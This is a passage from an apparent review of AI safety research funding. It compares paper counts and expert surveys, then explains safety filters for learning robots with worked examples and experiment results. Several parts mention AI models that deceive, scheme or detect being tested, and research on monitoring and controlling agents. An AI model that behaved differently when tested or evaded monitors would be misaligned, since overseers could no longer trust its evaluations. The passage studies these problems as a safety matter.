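Silva used another method and found signs of a similar gap. Only about 17 of the 2,182 safety papers (0.8%) used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Another 0.4% of the safety papers audited a system. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that little deployment-stage research is published, partly because outsiders struggle to get data on deployed systems.

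### Why the safety share ranges from 2% to 12%

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety differ widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, these articles made up about 2% of AI research, although their annual number grew by 312% over the period.

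ETO defined safety research very broadly, including security and other concerns commonly linked to safety. It trained a classifier to find matching articles in a collection that spans journals, conferences and many academic fields. The classifier sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety research. ETO also misses research that companies keep private and articles without English titles and abstracts, such as those available only in Chinese.

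Under the narrower definition, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, about 1% of their total. Safety's 8.3% share at ICLR and ICML in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that its share of all AI research has quadrupled from the 2% that ETO estimated.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used another broad definition, and Silva checked the narrow one against their classification. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They excluded preprints (papers posted online before peer review), partly because the same work often appears later at a conference.

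| Count | Papers searched | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 with safety keywords only | 2.8% |
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Three-conference count | 55,794 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
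| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from eleven institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

Strauss and colleagues' share is the highest partly because they counted only research on generative AI. Their sample also omits most of the world's institutions. In ETO's later figures, for 2019 to 2024, only 21% of safety articles had an author at an American organisation, although some articles lacked information on nationality. In the same figures, the German engineering company Bosch had 93 safety articles, ten more than the chipmaker Nvidia. A count limited to the developers of large language models would miss research by companies that put learned systems into cars and industrial machines.

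### From few papers to too little money

Companies do a lot of research that they never publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell across institutions between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. Research on monitoring and control is particularly likely to stay private, because a developer can use it on its own agents and may fear that published details would help someone evade the safeguards. An area with few published papers could therefore have large private budgets. Other developers and adopters would still have too little knowledge they could use, so a funder that wants public research might reasonably treat the shortage of papers as a gap.

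Safety researchers also share much of their work informally. One older collection of alignment research contained 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion website. Leaving such posts out of a paper count makes some areas look less studied than they are, but including them would create new problems because they vary greatly in length and quality.

Conference papers don't track grants closely either. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, appears in the acknowledgements of only 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available for the three-conference count. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only part of the acknowledgements. In 2025, Coefficient listed the oversight of untrustworthy AI agents among the topics it would fund, yet control has only nine papers.

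Papers also differ in cost. If two areas each receive $10 million, and a paper costs $50,000 in one and $500,000 in the other, the first will produce 200 papers and the second 20. A trial with robots or hospital staff may well cost ten times as much as running a standard test on a model. Almost 94% of Silva's safety papers relied on automated measurements.

Cost is a poor explanation for some of the largest gaps, however. The three conferences accepted 12 interpretability papers for every monitoring paper, and 73 for every control paper. Researchers in all three areas can often use the same models and computers, so a 73-fold difference in cost per paper is implausible. More likely, researchers do less work on monitoring and control, leave more of it unpublished, or publish more of it elsewhere.

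Changing labels can hide older research. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* had to add seven papers that its main search had missed, in part because several used older terms. Labels also affect apparent trends. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety area at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, but in Silva's data for 2020, work on understanding models made up more than half of safety papers, probably because Silva counted the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability research.

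Even when the labels stay the same, an area's share of papers can fall while its number of papers rises. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in Silva's count in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations rose from about six to about eight.

Classifier error matters most for small areas. Silva had a second language model repeat part of the work and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.89 for whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, but only 0.46 for whether that concern was central enough to count. Silva reviewed the 34 disagreements on the second question and sided with the original model in 29, which makes the overall total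 more credible.

The check gives much less assurance about an area with only a few dozen papers. In the three-conference count, the model classified 53,466 papers as outside safety. If just one in a thousand of those was about monitoring, the true number of monitoring papers would be about double the reported 53. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of the missing papers, so someone would have to check several thousand to find out whether there were any.

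## Which areas do experts say should get the next dollar?

Paper counts show where researchers have been working, but a funder needs to know where extra work would do the most good. Several groups have asked experts about this, each putting different questions to different kinds of people. The same kind of research can rank ninth on one list and 54th on another, so a funder also needs to know how each group made its list.

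### A hypothetical $10 million

In the main exercises, only O'Brien and colleagues asked about a specific sum of money, an extra $10 million over two years. Their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for tractability. An area's score is the product of the two averages, so the maximum is 25. Six areas came top:

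| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings of importance / tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 / 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 / 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 / 4 |
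| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 / 9 |
| Testing for cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 / 4 |
| Finding capabilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 / 16 |

Respondents preferred practical testing to theory. Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities, while the bottom three concern the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Every area in the category on interactions between several AI agents ranked in the top 30.

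The exact order at the top means little because so few people rated each area: the 546 assessments average about five per area. The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings, so at least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance 3, the average would have fallen to 4.5 and the area would have tied for fourth.

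The case for funding oversight of agents is stronger, because nine people rated it and their answers varied little. The search for missed capabilities had the most ratings of any area and the least disagreement, so its sixth-place ranking may be better evidence of promise than capability forecasting's first-place ranking.

Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people whose papers they had used as examples of each area. The survey was anonymous, so they couldn't check for this bias. This bias may help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both counts.

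### Security problems that are important but hard

Respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in some of the areas they thought most important. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, averaged 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain of hardware and software behind AI scored 4.57 and 3.00. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep a model secret even while it runs, scored 4.57 and 3.43.

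A second group, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion about confidential computing by a different method. *AI Security Priorities* sets out their agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and for containing AI agents that attack the computers they run on. They work at the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several other bodies.

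They began with five expert interviews, from which they drew up a list of about 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts. The authors combined the results in a formula:

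cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. The formula splits the value equally among all the projects on a problem, so a project with three existing competitors gets a quarter. This measures neglectedness crudely, because a small university team counts as much as a government programme and secret work doesn't count at all. "Effort" also includes organisational difficulty and the need for coordination, so the result isn't a return per dollar.

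The process's rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness have little in common. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89. A public collection of security guides and tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, at 42.73, but scored just 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

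Before averaging those importance scores, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of their scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a project's rank depends mostly on how many people gave it a 5.

The authors also declare commercial interests. Three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Two of the three highest cost-effectiveness scores went to protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for red-teaming, both of which could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

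RAND told independent reviewers about these conflicts of interest, then had them examine whether the conflicts had shaped the method or the recommendations. Outside experts did the scoring, which also gives some protection. But Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop, so a funder should want other evidence before paying for more audits or red-teaming. The finding that confidential computing has low cost-effectiveness is more credible, because it agrees with the results from O'Brien and colleagues' separate panel.

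### Formal verification and control engineering

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, it placed 54th of the 76 areas that received enough ratings to be ranked. It scored 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, based on 11 ratings of each kind, far more than most of the top areas received. Many of the raters probably work on the subject, so bias towards their own field is unlikely to explain the low score.

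A related area, designing AI systems so that people can verify them, came 45th and produced the widest disagreement in the survey. The variance of its ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with about 4.4 for an even split between 1s and 5s. Its middling average probably reflects a division between people who think the approach very promising and people who think it nearly hopeless.

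Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Much of the difference comes from what would be proved. O'Brien and colleagues asked about proofs that AI models and algorithms meet safety criteria. Gekker and colleagues mainly had in mind the software and networks around a model, such as a proof that an agent can't send more than a set amount of data out of a building. A limit on outgoing data is far easier to define than safe behaviour.

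Casper and Mindermann make a similar distinction in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Their research priorities include proofs about AI-written code and containment measures, but they judge that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave. The two rankings are compatible, because experts could reasonably doubt that anyone will soon prove a language model safe and still want proofs about the system that contains it.

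Formal verification ranked ninth, with a published average of 35.2. That average and the spread of the scores fit ten ratings: three 5s, five 4s and two 3s. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have dropped to 26.2 and formal verification would have fallen out of the top ten. Its cost-effectiveness was only 0.03. The figures imply that its effort multiplied by the number of competing projects was roughly 300 times as large as for the public collection of guides.

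Safe learning-based control seems to have done even worse in the survey, judging by the closest area that was scored. That area, applications of control theory in AI safety, came 72nd of 76, with 3.09 for importance and 2.60 for tractability. But O'Brien and colleagues had grouped it with decision theory and other theoretical subjects, and respondents chose which groups to rate, so many of its raters may have been theorists with little experience of robots or industrial plants.

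Two other relevant areas, safe reinforcement learning outside language models and the safety of robots, received two ratings or fewer, so O'Brien and colleagues left them out of the ranking, along with 27 others. Every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy was missing for the same reason. A funder who read only the ranking could think the missing areas had scored low.

The survey's threshold for severe harm, more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, may also have counted against control engineering. Injuries to individual workers by factory robots could add up to a lot of harm without any single accident coming close to that threshold.

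Neither of the other agendas fills the gap. Gekker and colleagues considered only security, and the Singapore Consensus leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. None of these exercises gives a funder a sound basis for comparing safe learning-based control with, say, monitoring AI agents.

### Agreement without a ranking

The Singapore Consensus has far more contributors than the other exercises, but it does not try to rank its priorities. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The writers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with earlier research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They then revised the text over several rounds of comments until it reflected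 points of broad agreement.

Casper and Mindermann's 2026 version updates that document in much the same way. A 14-member steering committee and participants in a second meeting commented on the text. The meeting, in May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries.

The 2025 version sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 version adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for the misuse and failures that prevention doesn't stop. The writers added it because incidents had grown. They also put more emphasis on three recent problems:

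- People increasingly misuse AI for cyberattacks and sexual abuse images.
- Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models.
- Some models can detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

A companion report covers the management of AI agents.

Contributors did not all agree on how to order these priorities. This makes the document less useful to someone with a fixed budget, who will find dozens of worthwhile topics and little help in choosing between them. The process also tends to favour familiar subjects, because it began with agendas that developers and government bodies had already written. A topic that all of them had missed would have been included only if someone raised it in the comments.

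Even so, all three exercises share some priorities, including oversight of AI agents. It came fourth in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Rules for what agents may do, and when they need permission, ranked third in importance at Gekker and colleagues' workshop. Casper and Mindermann want better ways to monitor agents as they run and to test groups of agents together. Few papers at the main machine learning conferences deal with monitoring or control, so oversight of agents has the best claim to be both important and short of published research.

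The case for more funding is weaker for interpretability as a whole. It accounts for far more papers, and two of its central areas, the foundations of the subject and the analysis of features and circuits inside models, came 55th and 60th in the survey. Checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th. A funder who trusts these ratings would fund tests of existing methods before further basic research.

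The exercises are less independent than they appear. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gave feedback on O'Brien and colleagues' survey and co-wrote the security agenda. The Singapore Consensus deliberately reuses earlier agendas. Researchers in this field often know each other's work well, so their agreement could reflect a shared blind spot.

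| Exercise | What people judged | Who judged | Result for formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Importance for preventing severe harm, and progress from $10 million over two years | 53 specialists, mostly in machine learning and computer science | 54th of 76 |
| Gekker and colleagues | Importance for AI security, then importance relative to effort and existing work | 14 workshop participants and seven people who estimated effort | Ninth in importance, outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness |
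| Casper and Mindermann | Which technical problems most need research | More than 100 participants from 13 countries | Included, without a rank |

### Research or advocacy?

O'Brien and colleagues and the Singapore Consensus considered only technical research. Michael Dickens asked whether the next dollar should go to research at all. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned him to look for neglected projects across AI safety and governance. After three months he recommended talking to policymakers about the risk of human extinction and drafting laws to reduce it. His other two top recommendations were about AI's effects on animals.

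Dickens argues mainly that research reduces risk only if companies or governments act on it. He believes technical research gets much more money than policy work, partly because AI companies fund it themselves, while most of their policy spending opposes safety regulation. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that policy researchers outnumber policy advocates three to one. He also thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive before a long research programme could produce useful results.

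He is more hopeful about regulation than about a technical solution. He thinks researchers are nowhere near knowing how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what people intend. Regulation is popular with the American public. A California safety bill, SB 1047, passed the state legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

The evidence on which areas are under-funded is thin. In the summary of his review, Dickens gives "quick estimates" that work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research, but he says he made no serious attempt to measure the difference. He also chose not to look for under-funded technical areas, because he lacked the expertise and other grantmakers were already doing so. His review is therefore not evidence that verification, or any other technical area, has enough money.

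Advocacy can also do harm. A badly written law could slow careful developers and leave reckless ones alone, and a clumsy campaign could turn politicians against the cause. Dickens thinks these risks are worth taking. He cites his own research, which found that peaceful protests increased public support, but he admits that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default.

His conclusion also depends on which harms a funder most wants to prevent. Dickens assumes that AI could cause human extinction and argues that this risk would justify even a delay of decades, despite the lost benefits. A hospital group that wants safer dosing software has little reason to accept that delay, and a law aimed at preventing extinction might do nothing for its patients.

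Experts' views on the risks themselves give Dickens some support. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave two risks the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, and competition in which companies or countries race ahead and release unsafe systems. Better technical methods would not stop such a race unless the competitors had a reason to use them.

The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from competition within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at no more than 10% with practical countermeasures. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was above 10% in both cases. This suggests that the experts expected policy or other practical steps to reduce the risk from competition a fair amount, and thought dangerous capabilities would be harder to deal with. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether research or advocacy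 would give better value.

### Is money the constraint?

Extra funding would help these areas only if someone could do the work. O'Brien and colleagues say that the field lacks both money and researchers with the right skills. The two shortages are hard to separate. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote in free-form answers that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Others may have agreed without mentioning it.

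Higher salaries can attract skilled people from other fields, but over a year or two much of their effect may be to move safety researchers between employers. Training new researchers takes longer. The UK's Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so plenty of people want to do this research, but it is less clear how many could do it well. An area with ten suitable specialists can't put $10 million to use as quickly as one with a thousand.

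A grant can't buy access to a model if the developer refuses. Casper and Mindermann say that limited access and transparency often make verification methods less effective. They want secure arrangements that would let outsiders check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments encourage developers to give researchers access before release and to waive fees for poorly funded groups.

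How much access to closed models matters depends on the research question. Researchers can develop many new methods on open-weight models, which are months behind the best closed ones but often good enough. Finding out whether a particular closed model is safe to release requires access to that model, so the developer's permission may help more than a large grant.

In some areas the research already exists but people don't use it. Casper and Mindermann say that researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives weren't strong enough to make companies act. They describe the science for preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images as comparatively mature, and blame slow standardisation, slow adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. Of these problems, only the removable safeguards obviously call for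 more technical research.

Adopters are slow too. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. A more accurate test wouldn't help the other 63% unless they started testing. If cost or difficulty put them off, research could still help by producing a cheaper, simpler test. If they had no reason to care, a law, an insurer's requirement or customer demand would probably do more.

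The tractability ratings in O'Brien and colleagues' survey are almost two years old and probably too low for work that AI does well. Respondents judged in early 2025 what $10 million could achieve, and AI systems now do a larger share of research work. The survey included an area on testing how well AI can automate AI research, but that area received too few ratings for a score.

Formal verification is a good candidate for higher funding priority. In the past, few engineers could use its tools, and verified software took enormous labour to produce. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to make verification much cheaper. A computer can check a finished proof, so people don't have to review every step an AI system writes, but they still have to make sure the specification describes what they want.

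Suppose automation raised formal verification's tractability rating in the survey from 3.09 to 4.25, the same as capability forecasting's. If its importance rating and every other area's score stayed the same, its score would rise from 11.8 to 16.2 and its rank from 54th to 19th. Other areas would improve too, so the real gain in rank would be smaller. But a funder who had dismissed verification because of its cost would have good reason to reconsider it.

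Automation also creates more work for safety researchers. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify the results. A funder could buy thousands of hours of AI research and still lack enough people to check the conclusions. Computing would then take a larger share of the budget, and expert reviewers would become harder to find.

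The benefits will also be uneven. An AI system can write code or search for a proof in hours, but it can't make a hospital treat a year's worth of patients any faster, and a robot has to run for months before anyone knows how its parts wear. Research that depends on this kind of evidence will still need time and the cooperation of the people who run the hospital or factory, even if it is fully funded.

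## How can a system that learns be kept within safe limits?

A funder can better judge whether safe learning-based control deserves more money by looking at what its methods can do and what they assume than by relying on expert surveys, which offer little help. Most of these methods work well when engineers can measure the danger as a number and have a good model of the machine. They work much less well when a robot has to recognise danger through a camera or follow a safety rule stated in ordinary words.

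### Why learning is risky in the physical world

A learned controller follows a policy, a trained rule for turning sensor readings into actions. In reinforcement learning, the system earns rewards for good results and usually learns that an action is bad by trying it or something similar. That is harmless in a video game, but a robot on a factory floor might have to hit people and shelves before it learned to avoid them.

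A system can still act unsafely during training even if its goal includes a safety limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration and the need for large amounts of data among the weaknesses of standard methods for learning under constraints. Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulation or from recordings of human operators, but a simulator can model friction or weight incorrectly, and the recordings rarely include accidents.

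In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of them with obstacles. On a cluttered table, the arm still completed the task but hit several objects on the way.

Smaller changes can also make a learned system less safe. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot that had learned under a safety constraint. When the obstacles' colour was changed, the robot's average safety cost per run rose from 14.6 to 22.6. A safety record from one set of conditions is weak evidence of safety in another, and a mathematical guarantee no longer applies once the real machine or its surroundings stop fitting the assumptions behind it.

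An action that breaks no safety limit now can still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the basic problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car on ice may already be unable to stop before a junction 30 metres away. A controller that checks only whether the car has entered the junction will react too late.

### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a safety budget to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each time step t the system receives a reward r for progress and a cost c for unsafe behaviour, and training looks for a policy that solves

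maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, d is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The training program usually maximises reward minus λ times cost. It raises the penalty λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average cost is under.

This method needs no equations describing the machine and can work directly from camera images, so it suits large robot models. If training succeeds, the policy's average cost stays within the budget under the conditions it trained in, but any single run can exceed it. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per run, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could have 100 collisions a day and still be within budget.

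*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated household robot and compared it with a similar model trained only for task success. Some violations, such as touching dangerous equipment, counted as one point for each time step they lasted, while others, such as damaging fragile objects near the target, counted as one point per incident.

| Task | Average cost, trained for success alone | Average cost, with safety constraint | Success rate, before and after |
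|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82% to 87% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91% to 93% |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 61% to 64% |

The total penalty fell by about 84% with no loss of success. But the robot still collects eight penalty points on an average fetching trip, which is too many to leave it unsupervised around small children.

### A safety filter, worked through

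A control barrier function gives a limit that applies at every moment, not on average. The engineer defines a margin h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A safety filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

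Suppose a robot has driven 8 m towards a wall that is 10 m from its starting point. Its position is x, so the margin is h = 10 − x = 2 m. The margin shrinks at the robot's speed, so with α = 0.5 per second, the rule limits that speed to 0.5h, or 1 m/s. The learned policy proposes 3 m/s, and the filter replaces this with 1 m/s, the nearest speed the rule allows. If the policy had proposed 0.6 m/s, the filter would have left it unchanged.

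The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 9 m and to 0.1 m/s at 9.8 m. A robot that always drives at the limit has a margin of 2e^(−0.5t) metres after t seconds, which is about 0.74 m after two seconds and 0.16 m after five. The margin never reaches zero, whatever the policy outputs.

This guarantee depends on the robot responding to commands as predicted. Uncertainty about its response lowers the speed the filter can allow. If the robot's true speed can exceed the command by 20%, the filter must keep 1.2 times the command below 1 m/s, so the highest safe command falls to about 0.83 m/s.

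Ignoring the 20% error would break the speed rule here, but it wouldn't cause a crash, because the error shrinks as the robot slows down. An error in the measured distance is worse, because if the sensors place the wall 0.3 m too far away, the filter will still allow the robot to hit the wall at 0.15 m/s. Subtracting 0.3 m from every measurement prevents this, provided the error is never larger than that.

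The same rule can govern an aircraft's height above the ground or the temperature of a chemical reactor. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C and is now at 180°C. With α = 0.1 per minute, the filter would let the temperature rise by at most 2°C a minute. But a reactor can keep getting hotter after its heater is turned off, so a margin based on temperature alone may be too simple.

Real machines also have many limits at once, so the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies all of them. Sometimes no such action exists, for example when a person steps in front of a robot that has a forklift close behind it. The guarantee holds only if a permitted action always exists and the machine can physically carry it out.

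### Reachability analysis

The simple filter assumed the robot could change speed instantly. Suppose instead that the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m to stop, so if it is moving at that speed 2 m from the wall, it will hit the wall whatever the controller does next.

Reachability analysis identifies all such doomed states in advance. It gives each state s a value:

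V(s) = the largest value, over all possible policies, of the smallest margin h that the machine will ever have

If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually leads to failure. If it is zero or more, at least one policy keeps the machine safe. In the braking example, the robot is safe as long as the square of its speed is at most four times the remaining distance. At 2 m from the wall, that allows about 2.8 m/s. The barrier rule allowed 1 m/s, so it was safe but kept the robot much slower than necessary. A full reachability calculation finds the largest safe region and sacrifices as little performance as possible.

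Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) write in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that classical methods of calculating V require engineers to know how the machine moves, describe it with a few numbers and specify every failure by hand. Newer methods learn an approximation of V from experience. They can handle camera images, but the approximation may be wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

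Tayal and Nambi used a learned approximation to train robot models. The model learned only from task reward where the approximation indicated that the robot could stay safe, and learned only how to get back to safety elsewhere. Across five simulated tasks, this cut safety costs by 21% to 74% compared with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report an average cut of 57%, though their figures for the separate tasks average about 47%. A run had to have no violations to count as a success, and even the improved models succeeded in only 32% to 68% of runs.

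### Switching to a simple trusted controller

Engineers can also let the learned policy control the machine for as long as a simpler backup controller could still keep it safe. Before each step, a monitor predicts whether the backup could still do so if the policy acted once more. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the robot is at 8 m, 2 m from the wall, and moving at 2.5 m/s. Its backup brakes slow it at 2 m/s², so stopping takes 1.56 m, and the monitor checks ten times a second. After another tenth of a second the robot would be 1.75 m from the wall, so the monitor lets the policy continue. One step later it would be 1.5 m away, too close to stop in time. The monitor therefore hands over to the brakes at 1.75 m, and the robot stops with 19 cm to spare.

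The backup only has to be safe, not good at the task, so it can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. If the machine starts in a state where the backup works and the predictions are correct, the backup can always keep it safe. The method also assumes that the machine has a safe state it can reach. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft needs a manoeuvre such as a climb or a holding pattern, and a chemical plant may need hours of cooling after a shutdown.

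A safety filter with a crude backup controller intervenes more often than necessary. If the backup can only brake, the filter will override the main controller even when steering would have avoided the obstacle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such methods and compares the situations in which each lets the main controller act without intervention.

The approach has strong roots in aerospace. Kerianne Hobbs, lead author of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on ways to certify learned controllers for aircraft and spacecraft. A road vehicle can respect every limit and still fail to settle on its intended path. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds guarantees of stability to address this and demonstrates the result in a driver-assistance scenario.

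### Experiments on general-purpose robot models

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which are large models that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the banana", and produce a robot's movements. A single model can do many tasks, so nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet.

Without a filter, these models are often unsafe even when they succeed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 of them in simulation against limits that included 200 newtons of contact force, a 15° tilt for objects in the gripper and 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. On tabletop tasks, fifteen models succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one. The most capable kitchen model succeeded in 82%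 of runs but stayed within the limits in only 50%.

Those percentages depend on the limits. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so the limit may have been unreasonable for that task.

Better models may also be somewhat safer. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that stronger models tended to have fewer unsafe successes, though all four of its main models had some. Fan and colleagues found only a weak link between success and safety when they compared models on the same set of tasks. Robot makers therefore shouldn't count on general progress to make their robots safe.

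Training a model on records of its safe and unsafe runs makes it a little safer. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs from one model, each pair containing a safe run and an unsafe one, and trained the model to prefer the safe run. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Filters have produced larger gains. Wilkinson and colleagues added a control barrier filter to a widely used robot model and tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter against moving hazards. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) includes 18 runs on a real robot. Tabbara and colleagues tried the harder task of building a single learned filter that works from camera images and takes its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the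 wine bottle", and they used it to guard controllers that ignored the rule.

| Experiment | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, obstacles on a table | 76.9% to 8.8% | 49.1% to 55.5% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*, moving hazards | 65.6% to 27.3% | 62.9% to 61.4% |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models*, real robot | 27.8% to 0% | 61.1% to 61.1% |
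| Tabbara and colleagues, placing a block | 76% to 46% | 100% to 40% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping a table | 84% to 72% | 62% to 6% (share of dirt wiped) |

The experiments used different tasks and definitions of a collision, so their figures can't be used to rank the filters. They suggest that filtering reduces performance only a little when the system can measure where obstacles are, and much more when it has to work out from images and words what to avoid.

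The average understates how much the filter reduced success on some tasks. In the group of tasks where Wilkinson and colleagues varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Often the model kept reaching for something that the filter blocked it from touching. The share of runs that succeeded without a collision still rose from 20.8% to 38.2%, so most of the successes lost with the filter were ones that had involved collisions.

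Wilkinson and colleagues also re-tested the filter from *VLSA* (2025), which protects only the robot's hand. With this filter, the robot collided in 27% of episodes, three times as often as with their own filter, but completed more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%). The two filters were about equal on tasks completed without a collision. The choice between them could reasonably depend on whether an adopter cares more about completing tasks or avoiding collisions.

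The evidence from real robots is much more limited. Zero collisions in 18 runs is encouraging, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% per run would have about a 5% chance of completing all 18 without a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a real arm completing its task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. This shows that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but it doesn't show how often the filter would fail in a year.

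### What engineers still can't guarantee

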